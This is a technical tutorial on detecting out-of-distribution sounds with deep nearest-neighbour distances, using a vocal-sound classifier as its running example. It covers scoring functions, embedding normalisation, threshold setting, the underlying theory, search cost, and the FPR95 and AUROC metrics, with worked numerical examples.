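# Detecting out-of-distribution audio and speech with deep nearest-neighbour distances

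## What is an out-of-distribution sound, and how can a model notice one?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It matters in audio because a sound classifier assigns one of its classes to any recording, even when none of them is right. Suppose a company tracks how much people cough in an office, using a classifier that sorts human vocal sounds into six classes: laughter, sighs, coughs, throat clearing, sneezes and sniffs. Somebody says "stop" to a smart speaker. The classifier has no class for speech, so it might label the word as a cough or a sigh. If it chooses cough, the day's count will be one too high.

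Gong, Yu and Glass (2022), in *Vocalsound*, collected training data for such a classifier. They gathered 21,024 recordings from 3,365 people, 3,504 for each class, and ran the clips through a speech recogniser to keep words out. A network they trained on these recordings classified about 90.5% of the test clips correctly. Every test clip belonged to one of the six classes, so that figure does not measure how the network handles other sounds, such as the word "stop". Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this case by training a classifier on the same dataset and then giving it sounds for which it had no class, including spoken commands and environmental noises.

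### From waveform to class probabilities

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. Bukhsh and Saeed use recordings with 16,000 readings per second. They first convert the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and each moment. The conversion cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. It then sums these energies into 64 bands between 60 and 7,800 Hz. The bands follow the mel scale, which is roughly how human hearing spaces pitches, so they are narrower at low frequencies and wider at high ones. Taking the logarithm reduces the gap between loud and quiet moments, so the quiet ones remain visible. About one second of sound becomes a grid of 98 columns and 64 rows.

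The remaining steps are much the same as for photographs. An encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, turns the grid into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the whole input. Bukhsh and Saeed's main encoder is MobileNet, a small network originally designed for images, and its embeddings have 1,024 numbers each. They take the embeddings from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output scores. All the embeddings lie in one feature space, and training tends to gather recordings of the same class into the same region of it, because the final layer must separate the classes using only the embedding.

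That final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input. (Gong and colleagues' own network differs here. It scores each class separately, so in principle all six scores could come out low. But every training clip belonged to one of the six classes, and nothing in the training rewarded a low score across the board.)

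### Why confidence does not show familiarity

A classifier's highest probability can fail to reveal an out-of-distribution sound, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a classifier with six classes gives "cough" a logit of 2 and the other five classes −3, softmax gives "cough" a probability of 97%. If the logits are 12 and 7 instead, the probability is still 97%. A probability of 97% therefore means that "cough" scored well above the other five classes, but the recording may resemble none of the six.

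The exponential makes this worse, since it turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor pushes the network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes. This happens because such a network behaves like a linear function far from the origin, so the gaps between logits keep growing with the factor. The proof needs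 inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values and the readings in a digital recording are bounded. The theorem therefore explains a tendency towards high confidence more than it predicts the network's confidence on any particular spoken word.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty over which of the known labels is correct from uncertainty over whether the input belongs with the training data at all. Confidence measures the first, and either uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Image classifiers were unsure about photographs that contained several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training data. They were about as sure about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, as about ordinary test photographs. The same should hold for sound.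 A noise halfway between a cough and a throat-clearing will get a low confidence even though it is familiar.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both values look high, so a detector can still use it.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

A recording is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which an input is OOD if its probability density under the training distribution is below some small value ε. The two definitions usually agree, but a very odd, real sneeze can come from the training distribution and still have a density below ε, which makes it ID under the first definition and OOD under the second.

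A sound can differ from the training data in two ways. It may belong to a class the model never learned, as the word "stop" does in the office, which researchers call semantic shift. Or the class may be familiar but the recording condition new, as with a cough recorded in a car or through a cheap microphone. This is called covariate or domain shift, and the correct label stays the same. Hofmann and colleagues tested semantic shift by training a network to tell seven kinds of machine apart by their sound and treating eight other machines as OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested covariate shift by adding airport, street and car noise to the test recordings for a recogniser of English phones, the individual sounds of speech. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested Chinese recordings, which don't fit neatly into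 either category because the language has new sounds and the recordings come from a different corpus.

Whether a detector should flag a new condition depends on the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues argue that when the change is mild, it is often better for a model to keep working than to flag the input. A cough counter, for example, would be of little use in a noisy kitchen if it rejected every cough there. Flagging seems more sensible when noise makes the model's output unreliable, as it did for the phone recogniser. Bukhsh and Saeed keep to the simpler case, describing OOD samples as those whose labels do not overlap with the classifier's.

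Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near, which closely resemble the training data, and far, which plainly differ from it. For a model that recognises English keywords, Spanish keywords are near and sneezes are far. Benchmarks define the two terms differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image detectors, near OOD data differ from the training data only in class, and far OOD data also differ obviously in style. In its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), every near group includes some data from the same source as the training images. *MultiOOD* (2024), a benchmark that combines video with other signals, treats held-out classes of the same dataset as near and other datasets as far. This approach can also be used for audio. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does something similar with ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, by splitting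 its 50 classes at random into 25 known and 25 unknown.

Similarity is hard to judge for ImageNet, a very large and varied image collection. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adopts a split between near and far OOD based on how hard the inputs are to detect, so near OOD is harder by definition. A near-OOD result from one benchmark can't be applied to another without checking how each defines "near".

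Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that uses many of the same methods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes it as training a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and testing it on all of them. The classifier must label the known classes correctly and reject the rest. With several known classes, this is nearly the same problem as OOD detection, and *MultiOOD* treats the two names as synonyms. They differ mostly in how they are tested, since work on OOD detection more often takes its unfamiliar inputs from other datasets.

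Anomaly detection is less closely related to out-of-distribution detection. It assigns no classes and uses only a notion of what is normal to find inputs that deviate markedly from the rest. Li and colleagues point out that such an input may be a rare event from the same distribution, so finding one does not show that the distribution has shifted. Salehi and colleagues add that anomaly detection, strictly speaking, allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data, and they reserve "novelty detection" for the case where the training data are all normal. Few people follow this distinction. For example, work on detecting faulty machines is called anomalous sound detection, although it usually starts from recordings of normal operation alone.

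### A score and a threshold

Nearly all of these detectors have the same two parts. A scoring function $S$ turns each input into a single number, where higher means more familiar, and a threshold $\gamma$ turns the number into a decision:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \geq \gamma, \quad \text{flag it as OOD if } S(x) < \gamma$$

The usual threshold, $\gamma$, accepts 95% of ID inputs. With 1,000 held-out vocal sounds, for example, $\gamma$ is the 950th highest score. Setting it requires no OOD recordings, but the detector will wrongly flag about one in twenty genuine coughs or sneezes, however well the score separates ID from OOD sounds. If the score is a distance, larger values mean less familiar sounds, so the detector flags inputs above the threshold instead.

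Detectors that work on an already trained model, without retraining it, are called post-hoc. The simplest of them, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the highest class probability itself, the maximum softmax probability or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) refines this with a method called ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (1,000 in one experiment) before the softmax. It also alters the input slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise it more for ID inputs than for OOD ones. Hein and colleagues note that rescaling the logits cannot detect the far-away inputs in their theorem.

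Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the probability with an energy, a sum over all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the score is $-E(x)$. (The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but says OOD inputs have lower energy, which is right only if the sign is flipped.) Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. The two imaginary coughs above, both at 97%, have energies of about −2 and −12. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, an image classifier gave a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

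*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) presents GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradient on the network's last-layer weights for a single training step towards equal probabilities for all classes. This gradient tends to be larger for ID inputs, whose predicted probabilities are further from equal.

MSP, ODIN and energy all score the logits, and *CORE* (2026) identifies a blind spot that scores of this type share. The final layer responds only to certain directions in the feature space. In the vocal-sound classifier it boils 1,024 numbers down to six, and whatever sets "stop" apart from a cough may lie in the part that it discards. The alternative is to score the embedding directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do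 so with the Mahalanobis distance. They average the training embeddings of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how widely embeddings scatter around their means in each direction. An input with embedding $z$ then gets the score

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

which is minus the squared distance to the closest class mean. The inverse of $\Sigma$ discounts directions in which familiar recordings vary a lot anyway. The formula fits if each class forms a single Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Laughter might not oblige: if giggles and guffaws form two separate clumps, their mean lies in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar sound that lands there gets an excellent score. A nearest-neighbour score works in the same feature space without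 the Gaussian assumption, by measuring the distance to individual training recordings.

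## How does a nearest-neighbour detector decide that a sound is unfamiliar?

A nearest-neighbour detector flags a sound as OOD if even the closest training recordings lie far from it in the feature space. The idea is old in anomaly detection, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, were the first to study it for OOD detection with a deep classifier, which they did on images. They were partly motivated by the failure of the Mahalanobis distance's Gaussian assumption on their own embeddings, where a standard normality test rejected that assumption for every class. Bukhsh and Saeed later ran the same algorithm on audio.

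### The algorithm

The first two steps happen once, after training. The other three happen for every new input.

1. Run each of the $n$ training recordings through the encoder $\phi$ and take its embedding from the penultimate layer.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, $z = \phi(x) / \lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2$, so that every vector has length 1. Store the results as the reference set.
3. Compute the embedding $z^*$ of the new input in the same way, and measure its Euclidean distance to each member of the reference set.
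4. Sort the distances and take the $k$-th smallest. This is the k-NN distance, $r_k(z^*)$.
5. Accept the input as ID if $r_k(z^*) \leq \tau$, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

In the notation of the previous section, the score is $S(x) = -r_k(z^*)$ and the threshold is $\gamma = -\tau$. The user picks $k$ in advance and sets the threshold by the same 95% rule.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by finding the k-NN distance of every reference embedding, sorting these $n$ distances in ascending order, and taking the one at position $n(1 - \alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of familiar inputs that one is willing to flag. Each search must exclude the embedding itself, which would otherwise count as its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The network has also already fitted its training recordings, so they may lie closer together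 than new recordings of the same kind, which would make the threshold too strict. Setting the threshold with held-out ID recordings avoids both problems.

Scaling to length 1 puts every embedding on the surface of a sphere. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The distance therefore depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, about 1.41 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that nearest-neighbour search on scaled embeddings is equivalent to searching by cosine similarity.

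### A small example

Real embeddings have a thousand or more numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose $k = 2$ and the reference set holds eight unit vectors, at 0, 10, 20, 30, 100, 110, 120 and 130 degrees. These form two clumps of four, which could be the giggles and guffaws from the previous section.

A new input lies at 12°. Its nearest neighbour is the vector at 10° and its second nearest is the one at 20°, which is 8° away, so its k-NN distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos 8°} \approx 0.140$. Another input lies in the gap, at 60°. Its nearest neighbour is at 30° and its second nearest is 40° away (the vectors at 20° and 100° tie), so its k-NN distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos 40°} \approx 0.684$.

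The threshold is based on the distance from each reference vector to its second-nearest neighbour among the other seven. This distance is 0.347 for the four vectors at the ends of the clumps and 0.174 for the four in the middle. If $\tau$ is 0.347, the detector accepts all eight, accepts the input at 12° and flags the one at 60°. It accepts anything between −10° and 40° or between 90° and 140°, and flags the rest of the circle. Nobody had to specify that the familiar region has two parts. The average of all eight vectors points at 65°, in the gap between the clumps, so a detector that used distance to the average would rate the input at 60° (distance 0.38) as more familiar than the one at 12° (distance 0.80).

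The choice of $k$ matters, as these distances for the same two inputs show:

| $k$ | Input at 12° | Input at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.518 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 1.389 | 0.845 |

At $k = 5$, the detector ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. Each clump has only four members, so the familiar input's fifth neighbour has to come from the other clump, 88° away. The input in the gap is moderately close to both clumps, so it scores as more familiar.

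### Why length matters

Without step 2, the lengths of the embeddings can swamp the angles between them. Suppose a normal clip has an embedding of length 30, and a training clip only 8° away has one of length 20. The distance between them is

$$\sqrt{30^2 + 20^2 - 2 \cdot 30 \cdot 20 \cdot \cos 8°} \approx 10.6$$

An unfamiliar clip of length 2, at 30° to a training clip of length 6, is only 4.4 away from it. That is less than half the normal clip's distance of 10.6, so the unfamiliar clip looks more familiar than the normal one. The normal clip's distance would still be 10 if it pointed in exactly the same direction as its neighbour, because two vectors can never be closer together than the difference between their lengths. After all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the distances are 0.140 for the normal clip and 0.518 for the unfamiliar one.

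On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that ID images had longer embeddings than OOD images, so the unscaled distances between familiar images were often large. They measured the detector's FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%, so the unscaled detector accepted about 99.5% of the OOD images. This is slightly worse than accepting 95% of all inputs at random.

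That figure probably overstates how much scaling helps an ordinary classifier. Müller and Hein tested scaling on 44 ImageNet models, though with the Mahalanobis distance. It lowered the FPR95 for 41 of them, and the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. By far the largest drop, from 95.5% to 44.5%, was for a ResNet-50, a common image network, with supervised contrastive training. Sun and colleagues used the same architecture and type of training in their test of scaling. Müller and Hein also report that OOD embeddings are not shorter than ID embeddings in general, so the explanation from ImageNet may not apply to every network.

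Short embeddings can cause detection errors. For example, black or single-colour images barely activate the network, so their embeddings are short, and the unscaled Mahalanobis distance tends to rate them as familiar. A nearly silent recording might cause the same problem. Bukhsh and Saeed scale their audio embeddings but do not report results without scaling, so how much scaling helps with sound is unknown.

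### The other design choices

Sun and colleagues used the same contrastively trained ImageNet model to test most of their other choices. They tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000. The best was 1,000 when the reference set held the full training data, and 10 when it held a random 1% of them, so the best $k$ shrank in proportion to the reference set. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training images per class. At $k = 1{,}000$ the k-th neighbour is therefore about as far out as it can be before it has to come from another class, as the fifth neighbour did in the table. This is no general rule, though. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training images per class, they used $k = 50$. Bukhsh and Saeed used 100 for vocal sounds and only 5 for English keywords. (How to choose $k$ without any OOD examples is a problem in its own right.)

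A very small $k$ has a different weakness, since one odd training recording is enough to make everything near it look familiar. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied such outliers in ImageNet. Most training embeddings cluster around a centre, but the outliers lie far from it and are on average closer to near-OOD images than to ID images. For each coordinate, their method finds the distance from the mean that a chosen percentage of the training data stay within, and moves any value beyond that limit back to it. This lowered the k-NN detector's FPR95 on near-OOD images by 5.65 points without worsening performance on far-OOD images.

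Contrastive training adds a projection head, a small extra network on top of the penultimate layer. Embeddings from the penultimate layer gave better results than those from the projection head on all four OOD test sets. Sun and colleagues think this is because the penultimate layer preserves more information, with 2,048 numbers per image compared with 128 in the projection head.

Training had a large effect on detection. An ordinary classifier is trained with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the right class. The members of a class can still be far apart, as long as the final layer can separate them from the rest. Supervised contrastive learning pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, which suits a distance-based detector much better. With contrastive training, the average FPR95 fell from 29.15% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and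 from 54.68% to 38.47% on ImageNet. Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from longer training, because the contrastive model trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for only 100. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 59.77% to 30.18% for photographs of plants and animals but rose from 10.90% to 15.55% for pictures of textures.

Contrastive training requires retraining the network, so it can't help someone who has to work with a finished model. ReAct, which Sun (2023) describes in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, can be added without retraining. It caps abnormally high values in the network's features when the model is in use, because OOD inputs tend to produce them. Adding ReAct to the contrastive ImageNet model lowered its FPR95 further, from 38.47% to 26.45%.

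Averaging the distances to all $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th, once each version had its own best $k$. Sun and colleagues preferred the k-th distance because it has a clearer theoretical meaning. Others use the average, and both are called "KNN". *Catalyst* (2026), for example, defines the KNN score as the average distance, and its formula has no scaling step. When comparing "KNN" results across papers, checking for a scaling step is more important than checking which distance was used.

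### From distance to density

The k-th distance has a clear meaning because it gives an estimate of how densely the ID data fill the space around an input. Draw a ball around the embedding $z$, just large enough to reach its k-th neighbour. The ball contains $k$ of the $n$ reference embeddings, so it should hold about $k/n$ of the ID probability. Density is probability divided by volume:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{n \cdot V(r_k(z))}$$

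Here $V(r)$ is the volume of a ball with radius $r$. Embeddings with $m$ numbers and length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, and this surface has $m - 1$ dimensions. The ball's share of it has a volume of about $c_b\, r^{m-1}$, where $c_b$ is a constant, so

$$\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k}{c_b\, n\, r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

Only $r_k(z)$ on the right-hand side varies between inputs, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, and thresholding the distance is equivalent to thresholding the density. The formula may also explain why the best $k$ fell from 1,000 to 10 when only 1% of the reference set remained, since $k/n$ stayed the same.

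In the example with eight vectors, the surface is a circle and the ball covers an arc of length about $2r$. The estimated density is $2/(8 \times 2 \times 0.140) \approx 0.9$ per radian at 12° and 0.18 at 60°. If the data were spread evenly around the circle, the density would be 0.16 everywhere.

With 1,024 numbers per embedding, a distance that is 10% larger lowers the estimated density by a factor of $1.1^{1023}$, or about $10^{42}$. Estimates this extreme are not realistic probabilities, but they do no harm as long as the detector uses them only to rank inputs.

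Sun and colleagues rely on an earlier result in which the estimate's expected error depends on two terms, $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ and $\sqrt{1/k}$. The first arises because the density may change within the ball, which is more of a problem when the ball is big. The second is random noise, which is larger when $k$ is small. With $m = 1{,}024$ and $k/n$ at one in a thousand, the first term is 0.993, and even a million times more data would only reduce it to about 0.98. Taken literally, the result guarantees almost nothing about accuracy for embeddings of this size. The estimate makes more sense if the embeddings stay near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. With ten dimensions, the first term would be 0.5 at the same $k/n$.

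Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, build this into a theory that they apply to audio embeddings. They let the local dimension $m(x)$ differ from place to place. For a large reference set, the k-NN distance is then approximately

$$d_k(x) \approx \left( \frac{k\, U}{n\, \rho(x)\, V_{m(x)}} \right)^{1/m(x)}$$

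where $\rho(x)$ is the local density, $V_{m(x)}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m(x)$ dimensions, and $U$ is a random term. The distance still grows as the density falls, but it now depends on the local dimension as well. Suppose the fraction is 0.001 at two places. The distance is 0.25 where the local dimension is 5, and 0.71 where it is 20. Two equally ordinary recordings can therefore get quite different distances if one kind of sound varies in more ways than the other. (Differences in density among normal sounds have the same effect, and they matter a great deal for machine recordings.)

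The random term $U$ depends on which recordings happened to be in the reference set. For a fixed $k$, adding more recordings does not make it disappear. As is usual for such counts, its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 45% for $k = 5$ and 10% for $k = 100$. The error in the distance is smaller because the formula takes the $m(x)$-th root.

### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues also prove that their detector makes the same decisions as a certain ideal rule. They suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs is OOD and write $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$ for the estimated density of these inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the estimated probability that an input with embedding $z$ is ID:

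$$\hat{p}(\text{ID} \mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{p}_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,\hat{p}_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

The ideal rule accepts the input if this probability is at least some level $\beta$. The difficulty is $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$, because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The theorem assumes that they are spread evenly, with a constant density $\hat{c}_0$, wherever the estimated ID density is below a cut-off, and that they never occur anywhere else. The cut-off is

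$$\frac{\beta\, \varepsilon\, \hat{c}_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The proof takes a few lines. Above the cut-off, $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$ is zero, so the probability of ID is 1 and the ideal rule accepts. Below it, $\hat{p}_{\text{out}}$ equals $\hat{c}_0$. Putting this into Bayes' rule gives a probability below $\beta$, so the ideal rule flags the input. All that remains is to turn the cut-off on density into a threshold on distance, using the formula for $\hat{p}_{\text{in}}$:

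$$\tau = \left( \frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\, \varepsilon\, c_b\, n\, \hat{c}_0} \right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

With this threshold, the k-NN detector and the ideal rule agree on every input.

The result is exact, but it matches the detector to a rule based on *estimated* densities, which can be poor in a space with many dimensions. It also depends heavily on the assumption that no OOD input lands where ID data are dense. If the encoder places the word "stop" in the middle of the coughs, the assumption is false, and the detector will accept the word. Real unfamiliar sounds are unlikely to be spread evenly either. Sun and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to avoid strong guesses about OOD data. This seems reasonable, but it means that the theorem justifies using distance when there is no better information, and gives little indication of how often the detector will be right. In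 practice, nobody knows $\varepsilon$ or $\hat{c}_0$, so the threshold comes from the 95% rule.

### Search time and memory

The detector has to keep its reference set for as long as it is in use. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes about 4 kilobytes, so 100,000 clips take about 410 megabytes, which is a lot for a smart speaker but not for a server. Vocalsound's 21,024 recordings would need about 86 megabytes. ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, at 2,048 numbers each, need more than 10 gigabytes.

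The simplest search compares the input with every stored embedding, which takes about 100 million multiplications for 100,000 clips. Sun and colleagues and Bukhsh and Saeed both used Faiss, a search library from Meta that offers exact search and several approximate kinds, described in *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). Sun and colleagues note that approximate search can handle billions of images within milliseconds, but they used an exact index in their own experiments, which compares the input with every embedding. Other exact methods are faster when the data has few dimensions, but according to Douze and colleagues they are no faster than the simple search when it has many.

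Approximate search starts to pay off above roughly 10,000 vectors. One common form, the inverted file, first sorts the reference set into clusters. For each input it finds the few clusters with the closest centres and searches only those. With $N$ vectors in $K$ clusters of equal size, a search of $P$ clusters takes

$$K + P \cdot \frac{N}{K}$$

distance computations. For 100,000 clips in 1,000 clusters, of which it searches ten, that makes 2,000 instead of 100,000. Real clusters differ in size, so this is only a rough guide.

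An approximate nearest-neighbour search can miss a true neighbour just across the border of a cluster. This error can only make the k-NN distance too large, so it leads to false alarms rather than missed OOD sounds. Setting the threshold with the same approximate index should make up for most of this.

Compression saves memory instead. Storing each number in one byte cuts the 410 megabytes to about 100. Product quantisation saves more by splitting each vector into pieces and replacing each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a small codebook. With 64 pieces of one byte each, the 100,000 clips fit into 6.4 megabytes. The resulting distances are approximate and can be too large or too small.

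Often the easiest way to speed up the search is to discard most of the reference set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet, about 13 images per class, and lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 barely changed, going from 54.68% to 54.32% for the ordinary model and from 38.47% to 39.18% for the contrastive model. The time per image for the ordinary model fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for a detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability, so the search added almost no time. ImageNet is unusually favourable for this because its classes are large and of similar size. In a sound collection where one class has 5,000 recordings and another has 50, a random 1% might leave the small class with one clip or none, and the detector would start to flag sounds from that class as unfamiliar. Drawing the same number of clips from each class would be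 safer.

### Listening to the neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search returns the positions of the closest embeddings along with their distances. If the operator has kept a list of which recording each embedding came from, a person can listen to the $k$ closest training clips and judge whether the decision makes sense. Bukhsh and Saeed count this among the method's advantages. A maximum softmax probability doesn't allow this check, because it is a single number that isn't linked to any recordings.

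Suppose the cough counter accepts the word "stop" as familiar. The closest reference clips might be coughs with a sharp onset, which would suggest that the encoder responds to the burst of noise at the start of the word. Or one of them might contain a spoken word, included by mistake when the data were collected, and the operator can delete that clip without retraining anything. If the detector wrongly flags a real cough, its neighbours may all come from a different microphone or a quieter room, and the operator can add recordings like the new one to the reference set.

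To listen to a flagged clip's neighbours, the operator has to store the recordings as well as the embeddings. One second of sound, at 16,000 readings and two bytes per reading, takes 32 kilobytes, eight times the size of its embedding. People who were recorded may not have agreed to have their recordings kept and played back. With $k = 100$, as for the vocal sounds, there are too many neighbours to hear them all for every flagged clip, so in practice the operator would listen only to the first few.

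Bukhsh and Saeed did not test whether hearing the nearest clips helps listeners make better decisions. Clips that are close by the encoder's measure may not sound similar to a person. If the nearest clips sound nothing like the input, the listener learns that the encoder grouped these sounds together, but not which feature it responded to.

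## What do false-positive rate and AUROC measure?

Researchers test a detector on clips known to be ID or OOD and count how often it wrongly flags a familiar sound or accepts an unfamiliar one. A stricter threshold lets fewer unfamiliar sounds through but flags more familiar ones, so a performance measure must either fix the threshold, as FPR95 does, or combine the results from many thresholds, as AUROC does.

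### Errors at one threshold

Take ID as the positive class, so that accepting a clip is a positive decision. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID clips that the detector accepts at threshold $\tau$, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD clips that it accepts:

$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{ID clips with } r_k \leq \tau}{\text{all ID clips}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{OOD clips with } r_k \leq \tau}{\text{all OOD clips}}$$

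A false positive is then an unfamiliar sound that the detector lets through, such as the word "stop" counted as a cough. A real cough that it flags is a false negative, although most people would call that a false alarm. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%.

Suppose four ID clips have k-NN distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD clips have distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Accepting at least 95% of the ID clips requires accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.6. The detector then also accepts the OOD clips at 0.25 and 0.5, so its FPR95 is 50%.

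### All thresholds at once

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the TPR against the FPR as the threshold rises from zero. AUROC is the area under it. In the example, the detector can accept two ID clips before it accepts any OOD clip, so the curve starts at a height of 50%. It stays there until the FPR reaches 25%, runs at 75% until the FPR reaches 50%, and then at 100% to the end. The area is

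$$0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8125$$

An easier way to get the same number is to pair every ID clip with every OOD clip and find the fraction of pairs in which the OOD clip has the larger distance. The OOD clip at 0.25 has a larger distance than two ID clips, the one at 0.5 has a larger distance than three, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 have larger distances than all four. That makes 13 of the 16 pairs, or 81.25%. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random OOD input gets a larger distance than a random ID input, with a tie counting as half.

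McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUROC in another form, as 1 minus an average FPR. Let each ID clip in turn set the threshold. The FPR is 0% at 0.1 and 0.2, 25% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.6, which averages 18.75%. FPR95 uses only one threshold from this list, near its strictest demand on the detector, so two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different FPR95:

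| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| OOD distances | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Correct pairs | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| AUROC | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| FPR95 | 75% | 25% |

Detector A gives one ID clip such a large distance that any threshold accepting it also accepts three OOD clips. Detector B gives one OOD clip a distance similar to those of the ID clips, so it will miss that clip at almost any useful threshold, but it makes no other mistake. B is better for someone who must accept nearly all ID clips, while A is better for someone who can tolerate flagging a quarter of them, because at a threshold of 0.3 it accepts no OOD clips.

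### Which class is positive?

Liang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Bukhsh and Saeed all treat ID as the positive class, but the field has never agreed on this. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found papers that use either convention and some that never state theirs. The *OpenOOD* benchmark even switched its positive class from ID to OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

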